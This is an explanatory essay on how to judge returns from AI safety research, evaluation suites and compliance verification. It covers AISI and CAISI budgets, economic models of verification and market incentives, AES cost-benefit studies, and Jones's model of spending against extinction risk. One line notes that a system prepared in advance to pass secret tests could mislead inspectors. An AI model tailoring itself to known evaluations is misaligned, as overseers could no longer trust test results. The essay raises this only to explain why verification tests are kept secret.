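# How to judge the returns on AI safety research and shared verification infrastructure

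## What is being judged, and what counts as a return

Governments, companies and charities pay for work that aims to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. The work includes research on safer systems, tests of what existing systems can do, and methods for checking that developers and states keep their commitments about AI. It competes with other uses of the same money, and even people who agree it is useful disagree about how to measure its worth.

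Suppose a funder is choosing between two projects that each cost £10 million. The first will save firms £15 million next year because their staff will spend fewer hours correcting mistakes in AI-written documents. The second may slightly lower the chance of a disaster that would kill a great many people, but nobody can observe that reduction directly. A funder who counts economic output will pick the first, while one who counts lives may well pick the second, although the case for it rests on figures that are partly guesses.

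### Three objects of spending

Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, whether by accident, by misuse or through loss of human control. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act as people intend. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, runs a fund for such research. In its first round, the fund awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Its backers include public agencies in Britain, Canada and Australia, charitable funders such as Schmidt Sciences, and AI developers. One developer, OpenAI, contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grant winners can also get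 computing power, advice from AISI's staff, and private investment for results that might become products. The research mainly produces knowledge, and its value depends on whether developers use it.

Evaluation infrastructure means the test suites, software, staff and computing power that people use to find out what an AI system can and will do. One example is Inspect, testing software that AISI released in May 2024 for anyone to use. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, holds ready-made tests. Each test has a set of tasks, a procedure for attempting them, and a scorer that marks the answers. A university or a regulator can download a test, run it on a model and compare the score with other people's, without having to write the test again.

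Money can also buy a way to check what a data centre does. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes one for two parties, such as rival states, that have agreed rules on AI but will not show each other their secrets. The state under inspection runs its computations on hardware that produces cryptographic commitments, which are codes that identify the data without revealing them. It later brings the data to a secure, neutral data centre that both states oversee. The centre checks the data against the codes, runs the inspecting state's tests on them in private, and releases only the results. The tests must also stay secret, because a test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and a state that knew the tests in advance could prepare its system to pass them.

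Harack expects the full scheme to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. A simpler version already works. The non-profit OpenMined, AISI and the developer Anthropic have shown they can inspect code together and then run it on private data from more than one organisation, with each keeping its own data hidden. Demonstrations of this kind rely on technologies such as confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that lets a computation run in secret. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not bet on it against a determined attack by the United States or China.

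### What public bodies spend now

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or DSIT (2025), set aside £66 million for AISI in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, which it says is enough to maintain current operations. The four-year total of £240 million is about 0.4 per cent of the department's research budget for the period. In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for the institute, and ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) confirms that the Budget included the money. If it covers the same four years, it adds £30 million a year, a 50 per cent increase.

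The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its fiscal 2026 budget is $11.0 million according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) and $10 million according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. For fiscal 2027, the administration has requested $28.0 million according to NIST and $27 million according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The gap probably comes from about $0.9 million of general budget adjustments, which NIST seems to include and the committee leaves out. The request was not yet law on 12 November 2026, when the Senate Appropriations Committee's spending bill (2026) was still a draft.

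Nobody seems sure how much funding CAISI should get. Representative Jay Obernolte has sponsored a bill that would write it into law and give it $20 million a year, yet he told a House hearing in July 2026 that the real need would be closer to $100 million. FedScoop reports that he had earlier proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because it was not possible to know exactly what the centre would need. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the same hearing that people able to test AI models can easily earn more at private companies, so recruiting them takes money. That helps explain what the tests cost but leaves open how much they are worth. Lawmakers have no agreed way to value what the money buys, so it is unsurprising that the proposed budgets range from $20 million to $100 million.

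### Two meanings of "verification"

Writers use "verification" for two activities with different benefits. Output verification means checking that an AI system's work is correct, as when a lawyer reviews a contract drafted by a model or a program tests each step of a mathematical proof. Compliance verification, Harack's main subject, means checking that a developer or state is following a rule or agreement about AI. Passing one kind of check is little evidence of passing the other. For example, a model may write faultless code even though its developer trained it in breach of an agreed limit.

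The gain from output verification goes mostly to whoever uses the work. If a firm handles 1,000 AI-drafted contracts a year, and a checking tool cuts the lawyer's time on each from 60 minutes to 15, the firm saves 750 hours and can estimate what they are worth in money. Compliance verification usually adds hours, and its gain comes from what other parties are willing to do once they have evidence of compliance. A company will follow a costly safety rule more readily if it can see that its competitors follow it too, and a state may forgo a military programme if it can see that its rival has none.

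Harack also expects commercial benefits. Customers could confirm that a service does not copy their data, and a company could use a single system to show that it meets corporate standards, domestic law and international agreements, at a lower cost than separate checks. He gives no figure for either benefit. Shared verification capacity means the tools, data and institutions that many parties can use for either kind of checking. The same spending on it may therefore both save hours and help parties keep agreements. Anyone adding up the returns has to estimate these two separately, because evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

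### The economic terms

*Productivity* is output per unit of input, most often per hour of work. If ten clerks settle 100 insurance claims a day, and 120 once they have an AI tool, their productivity has risen by 20 per cent. The productivity return on spending is the extra economic output it produces relative to its cost. A £100,000 tool that adds £300,000 of output returns £3 for each £1 spent.

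The *private return* is the gain to whoever pays, and the *social return* is the gain to everyone, including the payer. Suppose a developer spends £1 million finding a flaw in its models and saves £600,000 in repairs, while four competitors read the published result and save £500,000 each. The developer has lost £400,000, and society has gained £1.6 million. DSIT estimates that each pound of public research and development generates £8 of net benefits in the long run, which is a social return. The £8 is an average over all kinds of public research, and the figure for AI testing alone might be much higher or lower.

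An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. The £2 million that the four competitors saved is a beneficial externality. If a developer saves £1 million by skipping tests and criminals then use its model to do £3 million of damage to hospitals, that damage is a harmful one.

A *public good* is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and from which no one can easily be excluded. For example, a published test works equally well whether one laboratory uses it or a thousand do. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) gives a stable climate and the eradication of disease as examples, and distinguishes public goods from three other kinds. Private goods, such as an oil reserve, meet neither condition. Many users can share a club good, such as a satellite network, but its owner can keep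 people out. Common goods, such as ocean fish, are open to everyone, but each catch leaves fewer for others.

Spending on AI safety does not always buy a public good in this sense. The same test becomes a club good if only paying members can open it. An hour of an inspector's time is a private good, because an inspector who is busy in one data centre cannot visit another. For public goods, economists' rule of efficient supply adds together what every user would pay.

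The *present value* of a future benefit is the amount of money today that a funder would consider equal to it. It depends on the *discount rate*, the yearly rate at which a benefit counts for less the later it arrives. At 5 per cent, £1 million due in one year is worth about £952,000 today, and £1 million due in 20 years about £377,000.

The *benefit-cost ratio* is the present value of the benefits divided by the present value of the costs. A project that costs £10 million and brings benefits of £15 million has a ratio of 1.5, and any ratio above 1 means the benefits exceed the costs. But the ratio doesn't show how large the surplus is. A £10,000 project with a ratio of 5 leaves a surplus of £40,000, while the £10 million project leaves £5 million.

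The *value of a statistical life* is the total a group of people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death that together prevent one expected death. If each of 100,000 people would pay £20 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. The figure applies to small risks spread over many people, and it is not the price of any particular person's life.

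### Four questions inside one dispute

The funder's choice between the two £10 million projects depends on four questions: whose gains count, which gains count, over what period, and how to handle uncertainty. An example with invented figures shows how much each answer matters. Suppose the disaster would kill a million people in 20 years' time, the safety project lowers its chance by 1 in 100,000, and the value of a statistical life is £2 million. The project would then prevent ten deaths on average, worth £20 million. Its benefit-cost ratio before discounting would be 2, compared with 1.5 for the project that saves firms money.

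The project's value also depends on whose gains count. If one victim in a hundred would live in the funder's own country, a government that counts only its residents would value the safety project at £200,000. It depends too on which gains count, since a funder interested only in economic output would count the goods and services the victims would have produced, but not the deaths themselves. The period matters as much. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the £20 million shrinks to about £7.5 million, less than the project costs, and a funder who looks only ten years ahead would count no benefit. The 1 in 100,000 figure is itself a guess. If the true figure is 1 in 10,000, the project is worth £200 million, and if it is 1 in a million, £2 million. The funder has to decide whether to average such guesses, demand better evidence before paying, or insure against the worst case.

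The question of whether safety spending should be judged by "productivity or something else" combines several questions. Someone who rejects productivity as the measure may object that it ignores foreigners, deaths, later generations, or rare catastrophes, and each objection calls for a different remedy. Productivity can also be measured broadly. An analyst who counts the whole world's output over fifty years, including the effects of rare disasters, may rank projects much as someone who counts harm would, because a ruined economy produces very little. A measure of harm averted can be as narrow as the lawsuits that one firm avoids next year.

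Official justifications mix the criteria too. Gates and Szakal present the larger CAISI budget both as a way to speed the adoption of American AI abroad and as money for testing cyber, chemical and biological threats. HM Treasury argues that Britain will realise the economic opportunities of AI only if its infrastructure and businesses can withstand AI-enabled threats. When the UK government launched the Alignment Project, its press release described a lack of trust as one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, while AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called alignment one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of the time. Both claims may be true, and giving two justifications helps to win a budget, but it helps less in deciding how to spend it. If CAISI has a million dollars left and must choose between a standard that helps exporters and a test for chemical weapons knowledge,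 it needs some way to rank the two aims.

Five criteria can define what counts as a return. The productivity criterion ranks projects by the output they add to the economy for each pound spent. The harm-averted criterion ranks them by how much they reduce expected deaths, damage and other losses. The public-good criterion favours useful work that markets would leave unfunded. Evaluations can be judged by how much their results improve the decisions of developers and regulators. Compliance verification can be judged by the agreements that companies or states would refuse to sign, or could not trust, without it.

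## The case for judging by productivity

A funder who ranks projects by the output they add can measure what the money buys. Suppose a law firm saves 750 hours a year by using a tool to check AI-drafted contracts faster. If an hour of a lawyer's time costs the firm £100, the tool is worth £75,000 a year, and the firm can confirm that figure from its timesheets and payroll. People who disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe can still accept the figure.

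The same unit lets a finance ministry compare an AI test suite with a railway. The US Office of Management and Budget sets the government's cost of capital at 7 per cent a year, so an agency can check whether a testing programme earns more than that. This comparison would have helped the lawmakers who could not say whether CAISI needed $20 million or $100 million.

Auditors can also check later whether the promised savings happened. People who promise to save hospitals 100,000 hours have a reason to be careful, because others can see if they fall short. It is harder to tell whether someone has kept a promise to cut the chance of a disaster from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, since the disaster will probably not happen either way.

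Productivity gains also give firms a reason to pay for checking tools. A company that saves money with one will keep buying it after ministers lose interest. Some economists argue that the capacity to check AI work will determine how much the economy gains from AI.

### When a check is worth its cost

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a model around that claim in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can act with broad autonomy across many kinds of work. They argue that AI makes work cheap to produce but not to judge, so people's capacity to check it becomes the scarce resource.

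The model divides the economy into tasks and gives each task two costs. The first is the cost to automate, meaning what it costs to have an AI system do the task:

*cost to automate = difficulty ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)*

A task's difficulty is how much someone would have to measure to get it right. Doubling the computing power halves the cost of using AI for the task. A firm hands the task to AI once this cost falls below the wage of a person who could do it.

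The cost to verify is what it costs a person to establish that the work is right:

*cost to verify = wage × time until mistakes show ÷ experience*

Verifying work is more burdensome when its results take longer to appear, even if the inspection takes only an hour, because whoever approves the work remains answerable for it in the meantime. A programmer learns within milliseconds that code will not compile, while an investor may wait years to learn that a start-up was a bad investment. Experience reduces the burden because an expert can often foresee how the work will turn out.

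The model also has a verification budget, which is the most anyone will pay to check a task. Suppose checking an AI-written engineering report costs $40 and prevents mistakes that would cost the firm $30 on average, so the firm skips the check. Then a public body publishes a reference set of reports with known errors, and reviewers who use it finish in half the time. The check now costs $20, so the firm starts doing it.

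Each of these new checks gains the firm $10, because it costs $20 and prevents $30 of mistakes. The firm doesn't save the $20 fall in price, because it wasn't paying for the check before. A firm that faced mistakes costing $50 would already have been paying $40 for the check, so it saves the full $20. If firms make 600,000 new checks a year and save $20 on each of 200,000 old ones, the reference set is worth $10 million a year. If it costs $4 million a year to maintain, its benefit-cost ratio is 2.5.

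The two costs sort every task into one of four zones. The counts below describe an invented economy of ten equally large tasks.

| Zone | Can AI do it for less than a person's wage? | Is a check affordable? | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | 3 |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | 2 |
| Pure tacit | No | No | 2 |

The verifiable share is the three tasks in ten that AI can do cheaply and people can afford to check. In the model, only this part of AI's work adds to useful output.

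Catalini and colleagues also define a "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. In this example, the gap is six tasks in ten minus five, or one in ten. But three tasks in ten go unchecked, because AI cannot yet do two of the five checkable tasks cheaply. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this difference and attribute the danger to the unchecked tasks. Anyone who uses the model to set a budget should measure unchecked work directly, because the gap can be small even when much work goes unchecked.

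Unchecked work also uses up money and computing power on output that looks right and may not be. The model measures this loss as follows:

*loss = volume of AI work × share unchecked × degree of departure from what people intended*

If AI agents do 1,000 units of work, 30 per cent of it goes unchecked, and a tenth of the unchecked work isn't what people wanted, the economy has 30 fewer units to consume or invest. Catalini, interviewed for Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, compared the hidden risk to technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that someone will have to repair later.

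### What follows from the model and what goes into it

Some of the conclusions follow from the definitions by simple algebra. As computing power grows, the cost of automation falls until AI can do every task for less than a person's wage. The verifiable share can never exceed the share of tasks that people can afford to check. A bigger verification budget, more experienced checkers or quicker discovery of mistakes can enlarge the verifiable share but never shrink it. Shared test data helps people find mistakes sooner, so this result supports spending on it.

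These equations alone don't establish the larger claim that checking capacity caps the gains from AI. If AI agents do twice as much work and the verifiable share stays at three in ten, the amount of verified work also doubles. Gains are capped only if the share shrinks as the volume grows. Catalini and colleagues expect it to shrink because expert hours are limited. That is plausible, but their formula for the cost of a check does not depend on how many checks people have to make.

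They also assume that people gain the experience needed for checking from routine work or simulated practice, and none from checking itself. In their equations, if routine work falls from 30 hours a week to 10 and nobody adds practice, experience eventually falls by two-thirds and the cost of each check triples. This is too pessimistic for people who learn a good deal by reviewing other people's work.

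Whether training checkers looks like an excellent investment or a self-defeating one depends on how their pay rises with experience. The core model in Catalini and colleagues' paper holds wages fixed, so doubling a checker's experience halves the cost of a check. An extension lets pay rise faster than experience. If pay rises with experience to the power of 1.5, doubling experience raises the cost of a check by about 41 per cent. The paper contains no wage data to show which version is closer to the truth.

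AI systems might do the checking themselves, at a cost that falls with the price of computing. Catalini and colleagues call this a trap because they assume the checker shares the blind spots of the system it checks. Suppose a model makes mistakes in 10 contracts out of 100. A second model that misses one mistake in ten, independently of the first, would leave one bad contract, while one trained on the same data might leave eight. If real systems rarely resemble the second case, checking may not stay scarce for long, and building independent AI checkers could be the best use of a funder's money.

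Catalini and colleagues do not estimate the model from data and give no figure for the return on any kind of spending. They cite two findings that fit the model. Google's surveys of software teams link greater use of AI to less stable releases, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Other causes could explain both findings, and neither shows what a pound spent on checking would earn.

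Catalini and colleagues judge everything by useful output, but they still want governments to pay for verification because unchecked output harms third parties. If the mistakes in the earlier example of the $40 check also cost people outside the firm $25, the check would prevent $55 of damage. The firm would still skip the check because it counts only its own $30. Catalini and colleagues show formally that firms that bear only part of the harm check less than a planner who counted all of it would want.

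Their first remedy is to make firms liable for the damage, backed by compulsory insurance. In the example, full liability would raise the firm's verification budget from $30 to $55, and the firm would then buy the check. They concede that private insurers may be unable to cover the widest damage from systems close to AGI. They also want public money for certified datasets, records of past failures, standard testing software and independent auditors, which help many firms that did not pay for them. They therefore mean the social return, and a funder who counted only paying customers' savings would reject some of the projects they recommend.

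### What profit alone delivers

Firms have some reason to buy safety without public help. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much they would buy in a market where one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. In his example, travel agencies use the model as a chatbot, and an agency's reputation suffers if the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

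The provider and the agencies can all pay for extra safety training, which Tsoy measures by the amount of data it uses. The provider first decides how much to buy, then bargains with each agency over the fee for access. The agencies then add safety data of their own before competing for customers. The provider loses nothing directly when a chatbot misbehaves, so it invests only because it can charge more for a safer model.

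Each agency's cost of serving a customer has a fixed part and a part that safety data reduces:

*cost = a + b ÷ (safety data)^β*

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the size of the penalty for imperfect training, and β sets how fast the penalty falls. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the penalty. An agency keeps buying data until the next item costs more than it saves.

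Tsoy finds that competing agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the profits of the industry as a whole. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. It counts those customers as a gain, although its rivals have lost them. As a rough illustration, Tsoy's formulas can be applied to five agencies with a β of 1 and services halfway between unrelated and identical. For a given investment by the provider, each agency's model then ends up with about 53 per cent more safety data than would maximise the industry's profits.

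That may not be too much for society, because the same five agencies fall about 3 per cent short of the best level when welfare includes customers' gains from lower prices. If their services are more alike, at 0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1, they exceed the best level by about 9 per cent. Even that may be too low once the harm that accidents do to customers is included, which Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out and he covers only in an appendix.

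The provider, by contrast, may invest too little. Its safety data improves every agency's model, but it captures only part of the data's value in bargaining. Suppose the two sides have equal bargaining power, the agencies pay by subscription, and the usefulness of the provider's data to an agency grows with the square root of the amount. Then, while the agencies are still adding their own data, the provider buys only a quarter of the amount best for the industry.

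In that case the agencies make up the whole shortfall themselves. The chatbots end up just as safe, but five agencies have each paid for work that the provider could have done once. Safety suffers only when the provider's ideal investment would have achieved more than the agencies do on their own. A public subsidy for shared safety work might therefore save money in one market and prevent accidents in another, and an evaluator would need to know which it was doing.

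Tsoy also finds that a legal minimum for safety never lowers investment in his model, though a very strict one can drive the provider out of the market or lead agencies not to use AI. These results assume identical agencies, a single provider, perfect enforcement and a technology that does not radically change the industry.

The model's most important omission for a safety funder is catastrophic risk. Tsoy limits the model to lesser errors that become predictably rarer as training data grows. The agencies are generous with safety because accidents drive customers away, and that motive is much weaker when most of the victims of a disaster would be people who were never their customers.

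### What earlier public infrastructure returned

Governments were paying for shared technical infrastructure long before modern AI, and economists have since measured the results. Leech, Ferris and Scott (2018), in *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996‐2017*, studied AES, a method of scrambling data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The American government's previous standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), dated from 1977, and faster computers were making it possible to break. NIST announced an open competition for a successor in 1997. It received 15 designs, invited cryptographers around the world to attack them, and chose a winner in 2000.

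NIST's programme also includes checks that products implement the new standard, AES, correctly. The programme resembles a shared test suite for AI because a public body pays once for a trusted method that thousands of organisations then rely on. The whole programme cost about $2.6 million a year, adjusted for inflation.

To value it, Leech and colleagues had to imagine the world without it. They supposed that at least five rival methods would have competed until about 2005. After that, the industry would have settled on one of them, such as Camellia, a similar design from Japan. They then surveyed makers and users of encryption about the costs that AES had spared them. They asked about seven kinds of cost:

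- slower processing
- incompatible systems
- security breaches
- the effort of choosing products
- duplicated work on standards
- lost sales
- lower-quality hardware and software

| Whose benefits count | Benefits minus costs, in present value | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 74 respondents who put figures on their benefits | $844.5 million (valued in 1996) | 29 |
| 169 respondents, by extrapolation | $8.8 billion (valued in 2017) | 70 |
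| Selected sectors of the US economy, by extrapolation | $250.5 billion (valued in 2017) | 1,976 |

The programme's cost is the same in every row. Working back from the figures, it is about $30 million in 1996 values, or $127 million in 2017 values. The ratio rises 68-fold, from 29 to 1,976, because the lower rows add savings that Leech and colleagues inferred from a few dozen respondents' answers. NIST publicised both ratios when it announced the study. The 29 deserves more trust, and it is cautious in one respect, since only the benefits to 74 respondents are divided by the cost of a programme that served everyone.

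Even the 29 rests on people's estimates of what they would have spent if events had gone differently from some twenty years earlier. Industry associations encouraged their members to take part, and those who valued the standard may have been more willing to answer a survey that Leech and colleagues call relatively difficult.

The imagined world without AES is open to dispute too. The cryptographer Schneier, in *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2019), thinks people would have adopted other alternatives to triple-DES, a stopgap that applied the old method three times. If they had done so quickly, the study overstates what NIST achieved. But some American experts suggested to Leech and colleagues that Camellia would never have existed without NIST's competition. If so, the study understates NIST's achievement. Schneier still agrees that the benefits of a trusted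 standard exceed its cost by orders of magnitude.

The choice of which programmes to study matters as much as the method. Leech and colleagues report that other NIST assessments of this type found ratios between 3 and 113, so none recorded a loss. Failed programmes may have no users to survey, so these assessments may miss them. A funder choosing new projects also risks funding failures. If ten standards projects cost the same, and one returns 29 to 1 while the other nine return nothing, the ratio for all ten is 2.9 to 1.

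NIST had earlier commissioned a study of software testing from RTI, a research institute, which published it as *The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002). RTI compared the world as it was with one in which shared test methods and tools let programmers find bugs earlier. It surveyed software developers and users in transport manufacturing and financial services, then scaled their answers up to the whole country. It estimated that inadequate testing cost $59.5 billion a year and that feasible improvements could save $22.2 billion of that.

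Those figures show how large a problem shared testing might address, but they are not a return on investment. Nobody had built the improved infrastructure, and the study did not compare the cost of building it with the savings. The study also extrapolated a long way from two industries. Similarly, the estimated cost of faulty AI output should not be presented as the value of an AI testing programme, which could at best remove part of that cost.

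Gregory Tassey, for many years NIST's senior economist, supplied much of the reasoning behind such studies. He named the measurement methods, reference data and test procedures that a whole industry uses "infratechnology". Under his approach, evaluators look for savings at each stage of a product's life: research, production and sale. A shared AI test could save a developer time in research, help a hospital configure the system it bought, and spare the next hospital from repeating the trial. An evaluator who interviewed only the developer would miss the hospitals' savings. Tassey's approach makes the list of benefits more complete, but evaluators still have to estimate, for each benefit, what firms would have done without the public programme.

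For research spending as a whole, a common benchmark comes from Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers, in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020). They use no survey. They imagine a country that stops all research for one year, saves the money, and remains one year's growth poorer ever after. The benefit-cost ratio is then:

*ratio = growth rate ÷ (discount rate × research spending as a share of output)*

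With growth of 1.8 per cent a year, a discount rate of 5 per cent and research spending of 2.7 per cent of output, each dollar spent on research returns about $13. If the benefits took ten years to begin, discounting would reduce that to about $8. Jones and Summers make further adjustments, including one for the investment needed to put new ideas to use, and find it hard to bring the return below $4. Counting health gains and benefits to other countries can raise it above $20. DSIT's figure of £8 for each pound of public research falls within that range.

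The basic calculation attributes all growth in output per person to research, which is generous, and its result, like DSIT's figure, is only an average. It can still serve as a demanding hurdle. If ordinary research returns at least £4 for each £1, a safety project that returns £1.50 in saved working hours is a poor use of a research budget, unless it has other benefits that saved hours don't measure.

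### Losses that no output figure records

The main objection to judging by productivity is that output figures don't count averted disasters. Suppose an AI system that helps run a power grid has a flaw with a 1-in-50 chance each year of causing a $2 billion blackout. Engineers find and repair it for $5 million. In most years there would have been no blackout anyway, so comparing output before and after the repair shows $5 million spent and nothing gained.

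Catalini and colleagues point out that unchecked AI work can even raise measured output while losses build up. Their example is Zillow, an American property company that used an algorithm to help set the prices it paid for houses. The algorithm overvalued the houses, and the house-buying business collapsed in 2021. Until then, each overpriced purchase had looked like growth. A better test of the algorithm would have led Zillow to buy fewer houses, so an evaluator who counted purchases would have concluded that the test was bad for business.

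Defenders of the criterion can reply that avoided losses belong in the calculation. A 1-in-50 chance each year of losing $2 billion is an expected annual loss of $40 million, so the $5 million repair pays for itself eight times over in the first year. Leech and colleagues similarly counted security breaches among the costs that AES prevented, and asked users for the average yearly number of attacks on encrypted data over the past five years. Deaths can also be included if the evaluator puts a price on lives saved.

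The reply is sound, and it works well for breaches, which are common enough to count. It works less well for a disaster that has never happened, because someone has to estimate the probability and later experience does little to correct the estimate. If the chance of the blackout is 1 in 50 a year, a decade will pass without one about 82 per cent of the time. If the chance is 1 in 500, which would make the repair worth a tenth as much, that figure rises to about 98 per cent. After a decade without a blackout, an auditor can confirm how many hours a testing programme saved, but will have learned very little about which probability was right.

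## The case for judging by harm averted

A funder who judges by harm averted asks how likely a disaster is, how much damage it would do, and how much a project lowers its probability. The engineers who repaired the power grid would get credit for the $40 million of expected damage they prevent each year, even if there would have been no blackout in the next decade without the repairs.

Deaths count as losses whatever the victims would have produced. The funder multiplies the expected number of deaths prevented by the value of a statistical life. American agencies have had to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations since the Reagan administration, so officials already know the method. The case for spending heavily on AI safety applies the same method to much larger disasters.

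As Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, researchers estimate the price of a life by asking people what they would pay to remove a small risk of death, often about 1 in 10,000, or by observing how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of a life in 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

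### A rule for how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies these values to the chance that AI kills everyone. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3 per cent of them. He doesn't claim that 4 per cent was the right amount, but it suggests how much people will give up to stay alive.

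American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that is about 5 per cent of GDP a year. But this is the most people would pay to remove the whole risk, and no budget is sure to do that. Jones therefore builds a model that includes how effectively spending reduces the risk.

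In the model, a typical person has an income for one period, spends an amount *x* of it on reducing the risk of extinction, and consumes the rest, *c*. The risk, δ, falls as *x* rises. Anyone who survives the period has a remaining life worth *V*, after discounting.

Each extra dollar spent on safety costs the satisfaction it would have brought as consumption, *u′*. It also buys a small fall in the risk of losing *V*. The person should keep spending until the two are equal:

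*u′ = fall in risk per extra dollar × V*

Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by *u′ × c* turns this into a rule about shares of income:

*s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v*

Here *s* is the share of income to spend on reducing the risk. The elasticity, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, and *v* is the value of remaining life divided by consumption.

Jones puts in numbers that he considers low. He supposes that 1 per cent more spending would lower the risk by 0.01 per cent of its level, so a risk of 1 per cent would become 0.9999 per cent. That makes the elasticity 0.01. He sets the risk at 1 per cent over two decades. A life worth $10 million is about 180 times an American's yearly consumption of $56,000. The result is:

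*0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%*

In a January 2025 draft, Jones called spending at least 1.8 per cent of GDP "likely optimal". By March he had changed this to "could be optimal".

### What the full model recommends

The elasticity changes with the amount already spent, so the full model replaces it with a curve. At baseline, spending can remove at most half of the 1 per cent risk. Spending equal to one year's GDP removes half of that, which lowers the total risk to 0.75 per cent. A second year's worth lowers it to 0.625 per cent. The danger arrives after ten years, when a typical person who is 40 today will have 30 years left instead of 40, so Jones lowers the value of a life to $7.5 million.

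His calculations give these results:

| Assumption changed | Share of GDP to spend each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
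| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| People also value a future generation as large as today's population | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The recommended budget doesn't always rise when spending becomes more effective. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80 per cent of the removable risk instead of 50 per cent, the recommended share of GDP falls from 15.8 to 12.5 per cent, because a smaller sum achieves most of the reduction.

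Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values. The initial risk varied between 0 and 2 per cent, the share of that risk that could be removed between 0 and 100 per cent, and the value of a life between $5 million and $15 million. Recommended spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 per cent in 65.1 per cent of the runs and zero in 33.1 per cent. These results depend on the ranges Jones chose. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10 per cent, average recommended spending rose to 20.7 per cent of GDP and the share of runs with none fell to 12.8 per cent.

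The model recommends spending nothing when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones approximates the return on that first dollar as follows:

*return on first dollar = share of removable risk that a year's GDP removes × years of spending × value of removing all the removable risk*

The last term is measured in years of GDP. At baseline the return is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so spending is worthwhile. If spending is a fifth as effective, or if a fifth as much of the risk can be removed, the return drops to 0.6 and the best budget is zero.

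The main claims have hardly changed since the March draft. Jones still says in the abstract of the published chapter that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios, though he now refers to risks over "the next decade or two" instead of the next decade. His slides of August 2025 repeat the three simulation results. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, also reports an average of slightly more than 8 per cent.

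### A mismatch between costs and benefits

The baseline result fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, because the plan costs more than three times what it saves. Someone who gives up 15.8 per cent of their income every year for ten years loses about 1.6 years' consumption, or $88,000. In return, their risk of death falls from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. At $7.5 million a life, that reduction is worth about $25,000.

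The cause appears to be a mismatch in time periods. In the March draft, Jones counts the risk reduction from ten years of spending but compares it with one year's consumption. Over a ten-year period, *v* should be the value of life relative to ten years' consumption, which makes it 18 instead of 180.

With that correction, the return on the first dollar falls from 3 to 0.3, or about 0.4 without Jones's approximation, and optimal spending in the baseline model is zero. The share of simulations in which optimal spending is zero would also rise above 33.1 per cent. The earlier lower-bound example would give 0.18 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, instead of 1.8 per cent. That is still about $56 billion a year in the United States, thousands of times CAISI's budget, but it holds only if the elasticity is 0.01.

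Under the corrected model, large budgets can still be justified if safety spending works much better than Jones assumes. If spending a year's GDP removed 99 per cent of the removable risk instead of half, the best budget would be about 2 per cent of GDP a year. Justifying a large budget therefore requires evidence that the spending reduces risk, as well as a high value of life.

### Large sums without future generations

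Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the combined risk of such a catastrophe from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI at 17 per cent over the next century, or about 1.85 per cent over the next decade. On these estimates, an American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one during the decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

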